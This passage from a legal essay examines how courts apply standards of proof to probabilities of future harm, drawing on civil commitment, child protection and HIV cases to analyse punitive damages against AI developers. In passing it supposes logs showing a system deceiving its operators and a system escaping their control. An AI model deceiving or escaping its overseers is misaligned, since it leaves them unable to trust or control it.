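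This reply suits punitive damages, which punish conduct. McCarthy's theory allows a rule close to Weil's formula, under which whoever imposes a one-in-ten risk of a $100 loss pays $10 immediately. The theory normally doesn't require such calculations, because a guarantee of full compensation if the harm occurs is also fair payment for the risk. But that guarantee would be worthless after an uninsurable catastrophe, so the court would need the calculation. Handfield and Pisciotta admit that the size of a risk is often extremely difficult to discover. Their reply shows that a person can act wrongly by taking a risk that came to nothing. A jury can reach that conclusion without knowing the exact risk, as long as the risk was clearly too high. For example, it doesn't need to know how many chambers a revolver has to see that pointing it at someone is wrong. But it does need to know the size of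 the risk to charge a company $1 billion instead of $10 million.

### Proving the facts and estimating the rest

A court could apply the clear and convincing standard only to the facts behind a probability. The plaintiffs would have to prove to that standard what the system did, what the tests showed and what the company knew. The fact-finder would then estimate the risk from those facts, without having to be 75% sure of the estimate.

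The idea comes from the law on detaining people who may be dangerous. Some American statutes have required a court to find beyond a reasonable doubt that a person is "likely" to do substantial harm. Monahan and Wexler argued in 1978 that such a rule contains two separate standards (Jellema, 2025, *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*). "Likely" sets how large the risk must be, and "beyond a reasonable doubt" sets how confident the court must be in the evidence for it. Risk assessments place people in statistical groups by characteristics such as age, diagnosis and criminal record, which a court can verify with near certainty. If 60% of a group commit a violent crime within two years, proving beyond a reasonable doubt that someone belongs to the group proves that they pose a 60% risk.

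The same method works for much smaller risks. Tests on a batch of airbags might show that one in a thousand explodes, and a serial number can prove that a car's airbag came from that batch. The jury can then be nearly certain that the airbag had a one-in-a-thousand risk of exploding, because the rate comes from counting and nobody disputes which batch to count.

Jellema reports that Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, called the two-part standard a possible "sleight of hand" because it sounds like strong proof that a person will offend but requires only confidence in a prediction that may be weak. Slobogin would have experts testify only that a person's score matches those of a group in which a certain percentage offended. The danger of confusion is smaller with a one-in-a-thousand risk, because nobody will mistake that for near certainty. But jurors could still think the figure itself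 had met a demanding standard of proof, when only the facts behind it had.

Group rates can also be wrong. Dawid discusses a study of released offenders in which 52% of those with low activity in one part of the brain were rearrested within four years, compared with 31% of those with high activity. A scan could show beyond doubt which group an offender belonged to. But other researchers reanalysed the data and found that the study had overstated how well the scans predicted rearrest, and that adding the scans to a simpler model improved its accuracy by less than 3%.

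English child protection law separates facts from risk more strictly. A court can take a child into care if the child is "likely to suffer" significant harm. *In re H. and Others (Minors)* (1995), usually called Re H, is a House of Lords case in which a girl had accused her mother's partner of abusing her since she was seven or eight. The local council applied for care orders for three younger girls. After a jury acquitted the man, the council continued with the applications, relying only on the same allegations. The trial judge thought there was "a real possibility" that they were true but did not find them proved.

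All five Law Lords agreed that "likely" required only a real possibility of future harm. By three to two, they also held that this possibility must rest on facts proved on the balance of probabilities, the English name for the preponderance standard. The council had proved no abuse, so it lost. The Law Lords reaffirmed the rule in 2008 in *In re B (Children)*, usually called Re B, and added that a more serious allegation does not need stronger proof. Lady Hale restated the rule in the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013), explaining that parents would otherwise have to prove that they had not abused a child. The risk itself has no fixed threshold, but it must be one that a court cannot sensibly ignore given how grave the harm would be. This test makes claims about unlikely disasters easier to establish than the Texas wording does.

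Treating past facts as either true or false can distort the estimate of risk. Suppose there is a 40% probability that a man abused one child, and a 50% probability that he would harm another child if he abused the first. Ignoring any other source of danger, the second child's risk is 40% × 50%, or 20%. Under the English rule, the court must treat the abuse as if it never happened, so it puts the risk at zero. If the probability of past abuse rises to 51%, the court treats the abuse as certain and puts the risk at 50%.

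Lord Browne-Wilkinson, dissenting in Re H, compared the problem to an air-raid warning in 1940. Officials receive five unconfirmed sightings of what might be enemy bombers. They can't conclude that any one sighting was of an enemy bomber, but they can be satisfied that there is a risk of a raid. The proved fact is that the reports arrived, whether or not they were accurate.

For an AI developer, the dissent seems the better guide. If five ambiguous logs each suggested that a system might be deceiving its operators, those logs should have affected the developer's view of the risk, even if nobody can now prove that any of them showed deception. The majority wanted to protect families from the state acting on suspicion, and a company might ask for similar protection. But proof that the company received five warnings is more than suspicion, and the company can still argue about how seriously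 it should have taken them.

Even with that adjustment, the result depends heavily on what counts as a fact. In the invented case, the fact-finder put 30% of its belief on a risk of 1 in 100,000 and 70% on the two higher values combined. Suppose the 30% reflects the company's claim that the defect affected only one function, and the 70% the plaintiffs' claim that it affected the whole system. How far the defect extended is a fact about the software. At a standard of 75%, the plaintiffs have not proved their version, and a court following the English majority would set the risk at 1 in 100,000. Under the preponderance standard, they would have proved it, and the court would rule out the lowest value.

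Suppose the experts have examined the same software and agree about everything in it. They disagree only about how likely such a defect was to end in catastrophe, and there is no group of similar systems with a known rate of catastrophe. Even if the plaintiffs prove every fact almost to a certainty, the fact-finder's belief will still be split 30%, 50% and 20%. The heightened standard then does not protect the company against an error in the estimate, and the fact-finder still has to choose between $10 million, $1 billion and $10 billion.

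## How courts have treated proof that harm is likely

American courts already apply heightened standards of proof to predictions when they decide whether to confine somebody who may be dangerous. Such a standard could require the state to prove that the person will hurt someone, or only that there is a certain chance of it. Several courts have chosen the second reading, the one plaintiffs relying on Weil's theory would need. These courts disagree about how large the chance must be, and some refuse to specify it.

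### Addington and the limits of prediction

In December 1975, Texas police arrested Frank Addington for threatening to assault his mother, who then asked a court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. Addington admitted that he was mentally ill and disputed only whether he was dangerous. Two psychiatrists testified that he probably was. The judge told the jurors to look for "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence", and they found that he needed to be in hospital for his own protection or that of others.

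In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), Addington argued that the state should have had to meet the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires only clear and convincing evidence. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a preponderance of the evidence is not enough, because a patient who could lose his liberty should not have to share the risk of error equally with the state.

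Burger doubted that the criminal standard could work for such predictions. He wrote that it suits "specific, knowable facts", while psychiatric diagnosis depends largely on impressions. He seriously questioned whether a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone is both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. He thought a standard of proof had to balance protecting people's rights against what can be proved. Plaintiffs suing an AI developer could use that argument against a demand for more certainty than the science allows, though Burger was defending the clear and convincing standard, not a weaker one.

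His doubt makes more sense on some readings of "likely to be dangerous" than on others. If the state has to prove that a patient will attack somebody, near certainty is usually out of reach. If it has to prove only a one-in-ten chance, the record of a man who attacked someone after each of his last five releases might leave no reasonable doubt. Burger's opinion refers to "probable dangerousness" without indicating how probable the danger must be. No later Supreme Court ruling had filled the gap by 2014, according to Knighton, Murrie and colleagues, in *How Likely Is “Likely To Reoffend” in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*

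### What the state had to prove in Brooks

Starting with Washington in 1990, 20 states and the federal government passed laws for confining "sexually violent predators" after they finish their prison sentences. Washington, Kansas, California and Arizona chose proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard that Burger had thought might be unworkable. Washington's law covers people who have been convicted of or charged with sexual violence and whose mental abnormality or personality disorder makes them "likely" to commit more of it unless the state confines them.

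Scott Brooks had four convictions for such crimes, and in 1997 a jury found that he fitted the definition. In the Washington Supreme Court's *In re Detention of Brooks* (2001), he argued that the law let the state confine him on too little proof. The jury had to find only that he was more likely than not to reoffend, but he said the Constitution required reoffending to be highly probable. He also claimed that predictions of sexual reoffending were only 62% accurate, and that a jury could therefore follow its instructions and still commit someone whose real chance of reoffending was 25%.

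Justice Guy, writing for the majority, replied with the distinction that Monahan and Wexler had drawn between the size of a risk and confidence in it. The jurors had to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that Brooks's chance of reoffending exceeded 50%, but they did not have to be sure that he would reoffend. When courts say that clear and convincing evidence makes a fact "highly probable", they are describing the jurors' confidence, not the size of the risk.

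The Washington Supreme Court also distinguished the risk of reoffending, which is a frequency among similar offenders, from the standard of proof, which measures a juror's subjective belief. It compared the risk to a doctor's statement that a patient has an 80% chance of survival, which means that 80% of such patients survive. Similarly, an expert who calls an offender likely to reoffend means that more than 50 of every 100 similarly afflicted offenders would do so.

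Jurors can be unsure of a frequency, but the phrase "similarly afflicted" obscures the reference class problem, because the majority did not explain which group of offenders Brooks should be compared with. An AI catastrophe would have no comparison group, so the majority's distinction would have to rest on evidential probability instead.

Guy did not explain what jurors should do with the 62% figure either. Doubts about a prediction method can lower either a juror's estimate of the risk or the juror's confidence in that estimate. A juror who lowered both would count the same doubts twice.

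### "A fact, not a probability"

Justice Sanders called the majority's standard of proof "illusory". He argued that the state had to establish "a fact, not a probability", namely that Brooks's disorder would cause him to reoffend. He reasoned that being completely certain that something is likely amounts to proving by a preponderance of the evidence that it will happen, a standard *Addington* had ruled out. Jurors need only be sure beyond a reasonable doubt, not completely certain, so the majority's test could be weaker still.

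Sanders was right about the arithmetic. Suppose a juror is 95% sure that an offender has a 51% chance of reoffending, and puts the remaining 5% on there being no chance at all. If 95% is sure enough for a criminal conviction, the juror has met the majority's test. But the overall probability that this offender will commit another crime is

95% × 51% ≈ 48%,

so he will more likely than not do nothing.

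Sanders then imagined a murder statute under which prosecutors had to prove only that the defendant "likely" premeditated the killing, "likely" intended it and "likely" caused it. Jurors would still have to find each likelihood beyond a reasonable doubt. On the majority's reasoning, the standard of proof would be unchanged, yet prosecutors could win with far less evidence.

This warning is sound for past facts. Murder law punishes defendants who intended the death, and a defendant either did or didn't. "Likely" would describe only the jury's uncertainty about that fact. If a legislature required proof beyond a reasonable doubt only that the defendant likely intended the death, juries could in effect convict on a preponderance of the evidence, although the standard of proof would appear unchanged.

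The analogy is much weaker for laws about danger. At a commitment trial, the feared crime has not happened, and it may depend on things nobody can know yet, such as whom the person will meet. If the state had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he would reoffend, it could confine only people whose risk was around 90% or higher, based on the average figure judges gave for that standard. A legislature can reasonably decide that a smaller risk is enough. The risk itself is then what must be proved, so jurors who are sure of the risk are sure of everything the law requires. Laws against reckless endangerment work the same way, since a prosecutor must prove that the conduct was dangerous but not that anybody got hurt.

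In confinement cases, Sanders still has a moral objection that Guy's distinction doesn't resolve. If 100 people each have a 51% chance of reoffending, about 49 of them would not reoffend if released, but the state confines all 100. Someone who thinks confining those 49 is an error, and not just an acceptable consequence of a justified policy, will want the standard of proof to protect them.

Weil's proposal resembles the murder example even less than commitment does, because everyone at the trial would know that no catastrophe had followed. Plaintiffs who had to prove a catastrophe instead of a probability could never win. But Sanders's warning does apply to the past facts in such a case. Letting plaintiffs prove only that a developer "likely" knew about a defect would lower the standard of proof in the way he described.

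Sanders also fairly criticized the majority's use of precedent. The majority had found a 50% threshold in *Addington*, based on the psychiatrists' testimony that Addington was "probably" dangerous and Burger's phrase "probable dangerousness". But the Texas jury had decided whether Addington required hospitalization for his own welfare or the protection of others, a question that did not mention probability. Sanders went too far, however, in reading that question as requiring proof that harm would occur, because people can need protection from a danger that never materializes.

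A separate dissent agreed with the majority about proof but objected to the part of the ruling that decided the outcome. The majority threw out Brooks's commitment because his jury had not considered alternatives to full confinement. Two years later, in *In re the Det. of Thorell* (2003), the Washington Supreme Court overruled *Brooks* on those alternatives but did not change *Brooks*'s account of proof, which a state appeals court still quoted in 2014. Washington's legislature had also written "more probably than not" into the statute in 2001.

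### How likely is "likely"?

Robert Ward made much the same argument in Kansas. He had telephoned young girls and made sexual threats, and a jury found him to be a sexually violent predator. The Kansas Court of Appeals rejected his claim that the word "likely" reduced the state's burden to a preponderance of the evidence (*In re Care & Treatment of Ward*, 2006). Judge Buser pointed out that the U.S. Supreme Court had used the same word in *Addington* when it worried that the criminal standard might be too demanding.

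Kansas defines "likely" without a number. The person's propensity to commit sexual violence must be great enough "to pose a menace to the health and safety of others". The state's expert put Ward's chance of reconviction at 36%. A defense expert rescored the results and got 10% over 16 years. Neither figure by itself would have met Washington's 50% threshold, but a Kansas jury could decide that either one met the state's definition.

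Ward won a new trial anyway, because the state's lawyer had appealed to the jurors' fears for their own children. The lawyer ended by comparing Ward to an untreated pilot with a history of substance abuse, and asked whether the jurors would put their children on the plane. The comparison reverses the standard of proof, because a parent would refuse to do so if there were a reasonable doubt about the pilot, while the jurors were supposed to release Ward if they had a reasonable doubt that he was dangerous. Plaintiffs who seek punitive damages for an AI accident also have to prove the danger. Their lawyers might be tempted to use a similar comparison, since it seems natural to expect a developer to show that a system is safe before releasing it, but that may be a good rule for a regulator to adopt rather than one that applies at trial.

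California allows commitment for risks below 50%. In *People v. Roberge* (2003), a man with two rape convictions wanted the jury told that "likely" meant more likely than not. The California Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Kennard, rejected that definition. Jurors had to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt of "a serious and well-founded risk", which is much more than a mere possibility but need not exceed 50%. The court told judges to give jurors this definition in future trials. Omitting it had not hurt Roberge, because his own expert had put his chance of reoffending above 50%.

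A scoring tool had estimated Roberge's chance of another violent sexual offense at 32.7% within five years and 48.6% within ten. The risk depends heavily on the period, but neither "likely" nor "serious and well-founded" specifies one. An AI system might run for a month or for ten years, so a court would have to choose a period before anyone could estimate the risk of deploying it.

Arizona's judges went in the opposite direction from California's. The Arizona Supreme Court's *In re the Matter of Leon G* (2002) observed that "likely" has no fixed legal meaning, and concluded from the legislature's findings that it meant "highly probable". Knighton and colleagues surveyed all the American commitment laws of this kind and found similar disagreement across the country. These are some of the definitions, as they stood at the time of that survey:

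| State | What "likely" to reoffend means | Could a 40% risk be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | highly probable | No |
| Illinois | much more likely than not, but not a mathematical formula | No |
| Washington, Iowa and Wisconsin | more likely than not | No |
| California | a serious and well-founded risk | Yes |
| Massachusetts | more than a mere propensity or possibility, with no number | Yes |
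| North Dakota | a propensity great enough to threaten others | Yes |
| Texas | no definition | Up to the jury |

Courts in Washington, Kansas, California and Arizona have therefore settled that a heightened standard can apply to a probability without requiring near-certain harm, but not how large the probability must be. Weil's formula would require arguing over percentages, whereas North Dakota's highest court wanted to leave the probability vague, explaining that its definition "prevents a contest over percentage points".

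Texas combines the criminal standard with an undefined probability in death penalty cases too. Before a death sentence, jurors ordinarily must find beyond a reasonable doubt that there is "a probability" that the defendant would commit violent crimes and remain a threat to society. The statute gives no figure, and Texas courts let jurors use the word's ordinary meaning. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this system in *Jurek v. Texas* (1976). In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), it also let jurors hear psychiatrists predict a defendant's future violence, although the American Psychiatric Association had warned that two out of three such long-term predictions were wrong.

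California's bail law is the closest parallel to punitive damages because it applies the clear and convincing standard to a risk. The state constitution, which the California Supreme Court quotes in *In re Harris*, lets a judge refuse bail in some violent and sexual cases. The judge must find clear and convincing evidence of "a substantial likelihood" that releasing the defendant would result in great bodily harm to others. Neither "clear and convincing" nor "substantial likelihood" is defined as a numerical probability.

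The California Supreme Court's *In re White* (2020) applied this rule to Christopher White, whom police suspected of helping a friend try to kidnap and rape a 15-year-old girl. The trial judge denied him bail, and the Supreme Court upheld the denial. Midpage's summary of the case lists the victim's testimony and White's statements and conduct as the evidence that supported the prediction of harm. Evidently, what a person has done can convince a judge that harm is substantially likely. This would help plaintiffs who had evidence of an AI system's behavior but no statistics.

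The case also affects appeals. The law firm Horvitz & Levy noted that appeal judges must consider whether any court could have found clear and convincing evidence of a substantial likelihood of harm, and thought the justices might take a similar approach in other areas. Under that approach, a developer appealing against punitive damages could win by showing that no reasonable jury could have been highly confident that the risk was extreme, even if there was some evidence that it was. The California Supreme Court (2026) set out the same two-part wording in a more recent bail case.

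### What jurors called likely

If a statute leaves "likely" undefined, jurors set the threshold themselves. Knighton and colleagues surveyed jurors after 14 commitment trials in Montgomery County, Texas, between November 2009 and July 2010. Of the 168 jurors who reached verdicts, 153 filled in the questionnaire. In each of five yes-or-no questions, jurors judged whether an offender with a stated chance of committing a new sex crime was "likely" to commit one.

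| Chance of a new sex crime | Jurors who called it "likely" |
|---|---|
| 1% | 53.6% |
| 15% | 81.7% |
| 25% | 97.4% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 100% |

An earlier Texas study found that prosecutors charged 3.2% of released sex offenders with a new sexual offense within about five years. A juror who thinks a 1% chance is "likely" would therefore consider the typical released offender likely to reoffend, although the law is meant to identify the most dangerous.

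The exact percentages may be somewhat unreliable. The questions always ran from the lowest figure to the highest, and the researchers acknowledge that this order may have encouraged people to say yes early. All 14 juries had just voted to commit someone. The 153 answers also came from only 14 deliberations, so they were not independent, and the study had too few trials to correct for this.

The jurors' answers also depended on the case they had just heard. In each trial, a psychologist reported the offender's score on the Static-99, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from facts such as age and past crimes. Among jurors who heard a low or moderately low score, 74.4% called a 1% chance "likely", compared with 31.4% of those who heard a high score. If "likely" had a stable meaning for jurors, the score should have made no difference. The researchers suggest that jurors may have first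 decided to commit the offender and then adjusted the definition to fit. They also suggest that many jurors are bad with numbers, or that they were responding to how terrible the crime would be as well as how probable it was.

Judges may be fairly similar. Knighton and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Monahan and Silver asked 26 judges how high a risk of violence would justify short-term commitment. Their average answer was 26%, but about half the judges would have accepted 8% or less, and 11% of the judges would have accepted 1%.

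Such low thresholds make a heightened standard of proof much less protective. It is hard to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that a particular man is more likely than not to commit another rape, but easy to be sure that his chance of doing so is above 1%. A developer would face the same problem if jurors decided for themselves what counts as an extreme risk, and a catastrophe would give them even more reason to react to the severity of the harm. The survey doesn't show whether jurors would call a risk of one in a thousand "likely", because the lowest figure on the questionnaire was 1%.

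### Risks of one in a thousand and one in 500

In 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a new limit on workplace exposure to benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia. The federal workplace safety agency had cut the permitted level in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. The court rejected the change because the agency had not first found that the existing level posed a "significant" risk. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality of four justices, gave two examples. If the odds of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water were one in a billion, the risk clearly could not be significant. If the odds were one in a thousand that regularly breathing gasoline vapor would be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant.

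Stevens also required the agency to show that it was at least more likely than not that the exposure posed a significant risk. The agency did not need scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them. So the plurality did not vary the standard of proof with the size of the risk.

The example helps plaintiffs in an AI case less than it seems to. Stevens was interpreting a safety statute, under which an agency prevents future harm and nobody pays punitive damages. His one-in-a-thousand risk was also a risk to each person who breathed the vapor, so it resembles the risk from the defective implants more than it resembles a single shared chance of catastrophe.

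The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces considered a somewhat larger risk in a criminal case, *United States v. Gutierrez* (2015). A court-martial had convicted an air force sergeant with HIV of aggravated assault for having sex with several people without telling them he had the virus. The crime required a means or force "likely to produce death or grievous bodily harm". According to the expert testimony, read as favorably to the prosecution as possible, the chance of transmission was at most 1 in 500, and there was no evidence that he had infected anybody. The court held that such a chance did not make death or serious harm "likely" in plain English.

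One in 500 is 0.2%, the same figure as in Weil's clinical trial example and twice the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might call significant. Whether a legal rule requires a "significant" risk or "likely" harm can therefore decide a case before anyone considers how sure the fact-finder must be. If a statute requires harm to be "likely", as in the Texas and Alabama rulings on punitive damages, a 0.2% risk does not meet the requirement, even if the fact-finder is 99% sure of that figure.

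Military courts had previously avoided this result by considering only part of the risk. The Army Court of Criminal Appeals' *United States v. Private E2 Erica L. Hurts* quotes a 1993 precedent that dismissed "nice calculations of statistical probability". Under that precedent, judges considered how likely the virus was to cause death or serious harm once it had entered a victim's body, but not how likely it was to get there. If the chance of infection is 1 in 500 and 90% of infections cause serious harm, the overall risk is 0.18%, but the old method would have considered only the 90%. *Gutierrez* ended more than 20 years of such rulings, according to the Center for HIV Law and Policy's summary, *United States v. Gutierrez* (2015).

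Plaintiffs could argue similarly about AI, claiming that a system that escaped its operators' control would very probably cause a catastrophe while saying little about how improbable the escape was. After *Gutierrez*, a defendant would have a good argument that the risk created by the conduct includes every step between the conduct and the harm. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces (2015) relied on *Gutierrez* in another HIV case that November to reject convictions for reckless endangerment and aggravated assault. It still found enough evidence for the lesser offense of assault by battery, which does not require a likelihood of grave harm.

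In *Gutierrez*, the judges found that even the highest figure the evidence allowed was too low, so they did not have to consider how confident anyone was that it was correct. This reasoning would not settle the invented case if the legal threshold were one in a thousand, because the values the fact-finder considers possible range from well below that threshold to well above it.

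## Proof as confidence that the risk passes a threshold

Suppose the law in the invented case allowed punitive damages against any company that knowingly created a risk of catastrophe of at least one in a thousand. No state has such a rule, but it gives the jury a definite threshold to apply. The jury thinks the risk may have been a hundred times smaller than the threshold, or ten times larger. If it reads the standard of proof as the Washington Supreme Court did in *Brooks*, it has to ask how sure it is that the risk was at least one in a thousand.

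Let *t* be the threshold and *c* the standard of proof. The plaintiffs prove their claim when

P(risk ≥ *t*) ≥ *c*,

where P stands for the fact-finder's probability. To find it, add up the belief on every value at or above the threshold. In the invented case there is 50% on 1 in 1,000 and 20% on 1 in 100, so the fact-finder is 70% sure. The plaintiffs would win under the preponderance standard and lose at 75%. With other thresholds the results would be:

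| Threshold | Confidence that the risk was at least this large | More likely than not? | Clear and convincing (75%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70% | Yes | No |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | No | No |

The plaintiffs fail to prove a risk of 1 in 1,000 even though the average risk is two and a half times that:

(30% × 1/100,000) + (50% × 1/1,000) + (20% × 1/100) ≈ 1/400.

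Four fifths of this average comes from the 20% belief that the risk was 1 in 100. How far that value exceeds the threshold does not affect the threshold finding. If the highest value were 1 in 10 instead, the average would be about 1 in 49, but the fact-finder would still be only 70% sure that the risk was at least 1 in 1,000, and the plaintiffs would still lose.

This test is the same as requiring a lower bound. At a standard of 75%, the lower bound is the highest value that the fact-finder is at least 75% sure the risk reached. The plaintiffs have proved their claim if, and only if, that value is at or above the threshold. Statisticians would call it the 25th percentile, because about a quarter of the belief lies below it. In general, a standard of *c* requires the (1 − *c*) percentile of the distribution to be at least the threshold *t*. So for a threshold finding, heightened proof does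 commit a court to a cautious lower estimate. A juror doesn't have to calculate that estimate, because she makes the same comparison when she asks whether she is firmly convinced that the risk was extreme.

In the invented case, the lower bound is 1 in 100,000 because the fact-finder is only 70% sure of anything higher. If the standard were 70% instead of 75%, the lower bound would be 1 in 1,000 and the plaintiffs would win. A 70% standard is well within the range of judges' views. If the 124 trial judges' answers followed a bell curve, about 37% of them would put clear and convincing evidence at 70% or below.

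### How far the estimate must exceed the threshold

The lower bound jumps a hundredfold only because the example allows three values. A real fact-finder's belief would be smoother. The lognormal distribution is a convenient shape for it, a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the risk by ten. It suits small risks because people who disagree about them tend to differ by a multiple rather than a fixed number of percentage points.

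Suppose the fact-finder's median estimate is 1 in 1,000, meaning that the risk is equally likely to be above or below that, and suppose it is 90% sure that the risk lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. On any bell curve, such a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle, and the 25th percentile lies 0.674 standard deviations below the middle. Here 1.645 standard deviations correspond to a factor of ten. The 25th percentile is therefore below the median by a factor of

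10^(0.674/1.645) ≈ 2.6,

which puts the lower bound at about 1 in 2,600. To prove a risk of 1 in 1,000 at 75% with the same spread, the plaintiffs would have to raise the median to about 1 in 390. By then the average risk would be about 1 in 150, nearly seven times the threshold.

The necessary margin depends on how widely the fact-finder's belief is spread. This table gives the median estimate that plaintiffs would need in order to prove a risk of 1 in 1,000:

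| 90% range around the median | At 50% | At 75% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half to twice the median | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 750 | 1 in 580 |
| A tenth to ten times the median | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 390 | 1 in 170 |
| A thirtieth to thirty times the median | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 71 |

Under the preponderance standard, the spread makes no difference because only the median counts. Under a heightened standard, plaintiffs can strengthen their case by raising the estimate or narrowing the spread. A defendant can win by persuading the jury that nobody knows how large the risk was, without showing that it was small. This result is uncomfortable when the defendant caused the uncertainty by failing to run tests.

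### Vars on the standard and the threshold

Legal scholars developed this reading for sex offender commitment, where the threshold is often a 50% chance of reoffending. Vars (2012), in *Delineating Sexual Dangerousness*, took proof beyond a reasonable doubt to mean 90% confidence that an offender's true risk exceeds 50%. A prediction of 51% is not enough, because prediction tools make errors and the true risk could easily be a little lower. Vars used data on the errors of an actual risk assessment tool to find how high its prediction had to be, which was 65% according to Jellema. A more accurate tool would need a smaller margin above 50%.

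A recidivism prediction of 65% is 1.3 times the 50% threshold. In the lognormal example, 90% confidence requires a median estimate about six times the threshold. The recidivism margin is much smaller partly because researchers can follow thousands of released offenders and count new crimes. It is also smaller because a 50% risk can at most double, while an estimate of one in a thousand could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

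Vars's method needs a numerical prediction and a measure of its error, which many experts cannot supply. *Proving the Future in Criminal Cases* (Slobogin, 2025) describes a pretrial release tool that sorts defendants into six groups, with reoffending rates from 9% to 53%, and gives a confidence interval for each. A judge could look at the bottom of that interval, although a confidence interval is not strictly a degree of belief. Clinicians who rely on their own judgment have no such figures, and Slobogin would bar them from mentioning probabilities because any number would be "pure guesswork". An expert on AI catastrophe is in some ways closer to the clinician, because there are no past cases to count.

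Vars also argues that only an approach combining the standard of proof with the legal definition of "dangerous" is constitutional. Under the due process clause, courts decide whether a standard of proof is demanding enough by weighing the individual's interests against the government's, and Vars argues that they cannot do this properly without considering the definition too. The combination matters because nearly every offender would meet a very low threshold, such as that of the Texas jurors who called a 1% chance "likely", even if the law required proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

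Vars used decision theory, with assumptions that favored the government, to calculate the lowest likelihood of reoffending that could justify commitment. Only one of the 20 jurisdictions with these laws required a likelihood close to that. Vars concluded that thousands of people had been detained under unconstitutional standards.

The argument that a court must look at both numbers seems right. Deriving a constitutional minimum from it is harder, because the answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and people disagree widely about that. Jellema reports a survey about the use of restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought one unnecessary use was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses. Under the simple formula based on how bad the two mistakes are, *a*/(*a*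 + *b*), the patients' answer gives a threshold of 99% and the psychiatrists' gives 12.5%. Vars partly addresses this problem by making assumptions in the government's favor, since a law that fails under those assumptions would also fail under stricter ones. But a government lawyer could still argue that they were not favorable enough.

A legislature writing a punitive damages rule for AI would also have to consider both the risk threshold and the confidence required. Slobogin wants courts to set the threshold when legislators have not. His example is a rule requiring clear and convincing proof that a person will more likely than not commit a violent act within five years if not imprisoned. The rule specifies a level of risk, a harm, a period, and the measure that would prevent the harm. A comparable AI rule might concern the chance that a system would kill more than a million people within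 two years of release if the developer left out a particular safeguard. Without those details, two jurors who are each 80% sure that the risk reached one in a thousand may have different risks in mind.

### Multiplying the two figures

Slobogin has proposed a different way to combine the standard with the threshold. In a passage from the 2021 book *Just Algorithms*, which Jellema quotes, Slobogin multiplies them. To prove a 51% risk with 90% certainty, the state would have to show that about

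51% × 90% ≈ 46%

of the people in the offender's risk category will commit a violent act. (Slobogin rounds this to 45%.) Vars would require a prediction of 65% for nearly the same finding. On Vars's reading, doubt about the estimate means that the state has to show a risk above the threshold, while on Slobogin's reading the state can succeed with a risk below it.

The multiplied figure can't represent 90% confidence that a risk is at least 51%. Suppose a study were so large and careful that everyone accepted its finding that exactly 46% of a certain group reoffend. A fact-finder who relied on it would be certain that the risk was below 51%, yet the state would have met Slobogin's test. Multiplying also gives an odd result in ordinary civil cases. With a 50% standard of proof, a plaintiff who had to prove a 51% risk would need to show a risk of only about 26%.

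Still, the product does tell us something about the average risk. Suppose a fact-finder is 90% sure that the risk is at least 51%. That part of its belief contributes at least 90% × 51% to the average. The other 10% contributes at least zero, because a risk can't be negative. The average is therefore at least 46%. In general, if the risk is at least *t* with probability *c*, then

average risk ≥ *c* × *t*.

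Justice Sanders's complaint in *Brooks* relied on the same arithmetic, with 95% instead of 90%. The product is the worst case, in which the risk is either just at the threshold or zero.

If the fact-finder is at least 75% sure that the risk was at least 1 in 1,000, the average risk must be at least 1 in 1,333. But an average that high doesn't prove that the fact-finder is 75% sure the risk reached 1 in 1,000. Two other companies can be compared with the one in the invented case. The fact-finder is 80% sure that the second company's risk was exactly 1 in 1,000 and sees a 20% chance that there was no risk. The fact-finder is certain that the third company's risk was 1 in 1,200.

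| Company | Average risk | Confidence that the risk was at least 1 in 1,000 | Proved at 75% on Vars's reading? | Average above 1 in 1,333? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 1 in 400 | 70% | No | Yes |
| Second company | 1 in 1,250 | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Third company | 1 in 1,200 | 0% | No | Yes |

If a court applied the multiplied figure to the average risk, it would hold all three companies liable, including the third, which everyone agrees was below the legal limit. Under Vars's reading, the court would avoid that mistake but hold only the second company liable, although the company in the invented case created an average risk about three times as large.

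These numbers make Slobogin's "sleight of hand" charge easier to assess. In *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing* (2011), Slobogin made much the same criticism of the Texas death penalty statute. Slobogin pointed out that because the statute requires only "a probability" of violence, jurors could make the finding even when the chance of another crime was below 50%, and even when the crime they feared was a simple assault. If "a probability" meant a risk of at least 20%, a juror could be 90% sure that the risk was that high while the average risk was as low as 18%.

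That is a good reason to distrust the label, but the two-part test is coherent. Slobogin's remedy is to raise the threshold, so that the government has to prove a greater risk the more drastically it wants to intervene. Risk here includes both the probability of the harm and its severity. Slobogin starts from the police stop, which requires about 20% to 30% certainty and can last about 20 minutes. Imprisonment to prevent crime might then require a risk of around 50%, longer confinement would require more, and execution would require near certainty of a seriously violent crime. Punitive damages take a company's money rather than a person's freedom, and an AI catastrophe would be far worse than an assault, so by the same reasoning a low threshold for catastrophic risk could be defensible, as long as the statute stated it openly.

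### Whether doubt should always help the defendant

Jellema's 2025 survey of this debate discusses Vars's reading alongside Monahan and Wexler's. Jellema suggests a reason for the extra layer of proof: confinement is so serious that a court should be confident in its estimate of the risk, even if the risk itself can be fairly low.

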